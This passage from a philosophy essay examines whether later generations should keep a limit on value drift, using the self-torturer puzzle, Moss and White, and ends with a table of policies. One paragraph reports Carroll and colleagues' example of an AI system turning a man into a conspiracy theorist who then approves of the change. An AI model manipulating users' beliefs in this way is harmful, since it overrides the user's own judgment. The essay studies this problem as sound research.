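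Quinn's solution is for the self-torturer to choose an acceptable stopping point and stick to it. But when he gets there, he will still prefer to take one more step. On the usual theory of instrumental rationality, he should not give up what he prefers, all things considered.

Tenenbaum and Raffman propose a solution based on "vague projects", which people do not complete at any definite moment. Avoiding a life of severe pain and preserving a civilization that cares about bliss and contact with reality could both be such projects. No single shift of 0.2 ruins the second project, so no particular generation has to be the one that refuses. But if every generation accepts its shift for this reason, the project will fail. People who care about the project therefore have a reason to refuse some shifts, even though they cannot say which.

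The self-torturer differs from a civilization in two ways. He still hates pain at setting 1,000, so he regrets having gone so far, whereas the producers in the running case are content with how their values have drifted. He also made the plan himself, while later generations would have to keep a plan that other people made.

### Whether later generations should keep the plan

In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Sarah Moss objects to Williams's theory and argues that there are no essentially diachronic norms of rationality. Roughly, what it is rational for someone to do depends on their present state of mind, not on what they decided earlier. If even a person's own earlier decisions don't bind them, it is hard to see how a plan could bind people born after it was made.

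Defenders of the plan could instead draw on White (2017), who argues that we should not assess the self-torturer's choices by any plan or intention the self-torturer has actually adopted. If White is right, later generations could have a reason to stop even though they never adopted a plan. But that reason would have to come from something other than the first generation's decision.

One reason for later people to respect an inherited limit is their own interest in the future. Each generation faces the same problem with its descendants and may want them to respect a limit, so it sets a bad example if it ignores the one it inherited. An old plan is also useful evidence of how far values have moved, and later people can ask whether argument, chance or competition moved them. Moss's view is compatible with both reasons, because they depend on what later people believe and want at the time.

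However, each generation will want a different limit. The first would choose 0.5, the second 0.7 and the third 0.9, because each measures from its own centre. If each generation redraws the limit, the limit moves as fast as values do and never stops the drift.

People should therefore set the limit early enough that those who reach it still share most of the values behind it. At a distance of 0.4, reached after two generations, 60 per cent of the first generation's shared ground is still acceptable under every idealization of both generations. After five generations, only a single point of it is left. By the time the producers value only output, they would have little reason to keep the plan unless it increased production.

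### From rules to policies

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of judging an AI system when its users' preferences change. Each one either encourages the system to influence users in undesirable ways or is too cautious. Judging by users' initial preferences tends to lock those preferences in, while judging by their final preferences lets the system shape them freely. A society that judged drift only by its present attitudes or only by its descendants' values would run the same risks.

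Even trying to satisfy initial preferences may not preserve them. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If an assistant helps him succeed, he will come to hate the life he wanted. Someone who wants to preserve a value therefore needs to consider how pursuing it will change people, as well as whether they are pursuing it now.

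Carroll and colleagues also show that the same mathematical description can fit both welcome and unwelcome changes. In their main example, a system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist who then approves of what it did. The same numbers can also fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. We therefore need to know what causes drift as well as how far it goes.

The table below combines the cause of drift with the degree of indeterminacy. Guided change means letting values change while encouraging reflection and limiting changes that are hard to reverse. Moderate spread is the most likely case for real people.

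| Degree of indeterminacy | Drift through reflection | Drift through chance | Drift through selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Let drift run, assuming people are correcting mistakes and not just getting used to things. | Guided change, assuming we can recognize steps towards the values that reflection would produce. | Lock in a few protections, assuming reflection has already settled them and competition would remove them. Otherwise, guided change. |
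| Moderate spread | Let drift run, assuming people can still return to the options they reject. | Guided change with an early limit, assuming there is shared ground and later generations will keep to the limit. | Guided change, assuming every idealization ranks some available alternative above the drifted future. If they disagree, the unanimity rule also permits letting drift run. |
| Near-total spread | Let drift run, assuming no available alternative is better under every idealization. | Let drift run, assuming the unanimity rule is correct. | Let drift run, assuming the unanimity rule is correct. The worst-case rule may instead support guided change towards a compromise, if we can compare scores across idealizations. |
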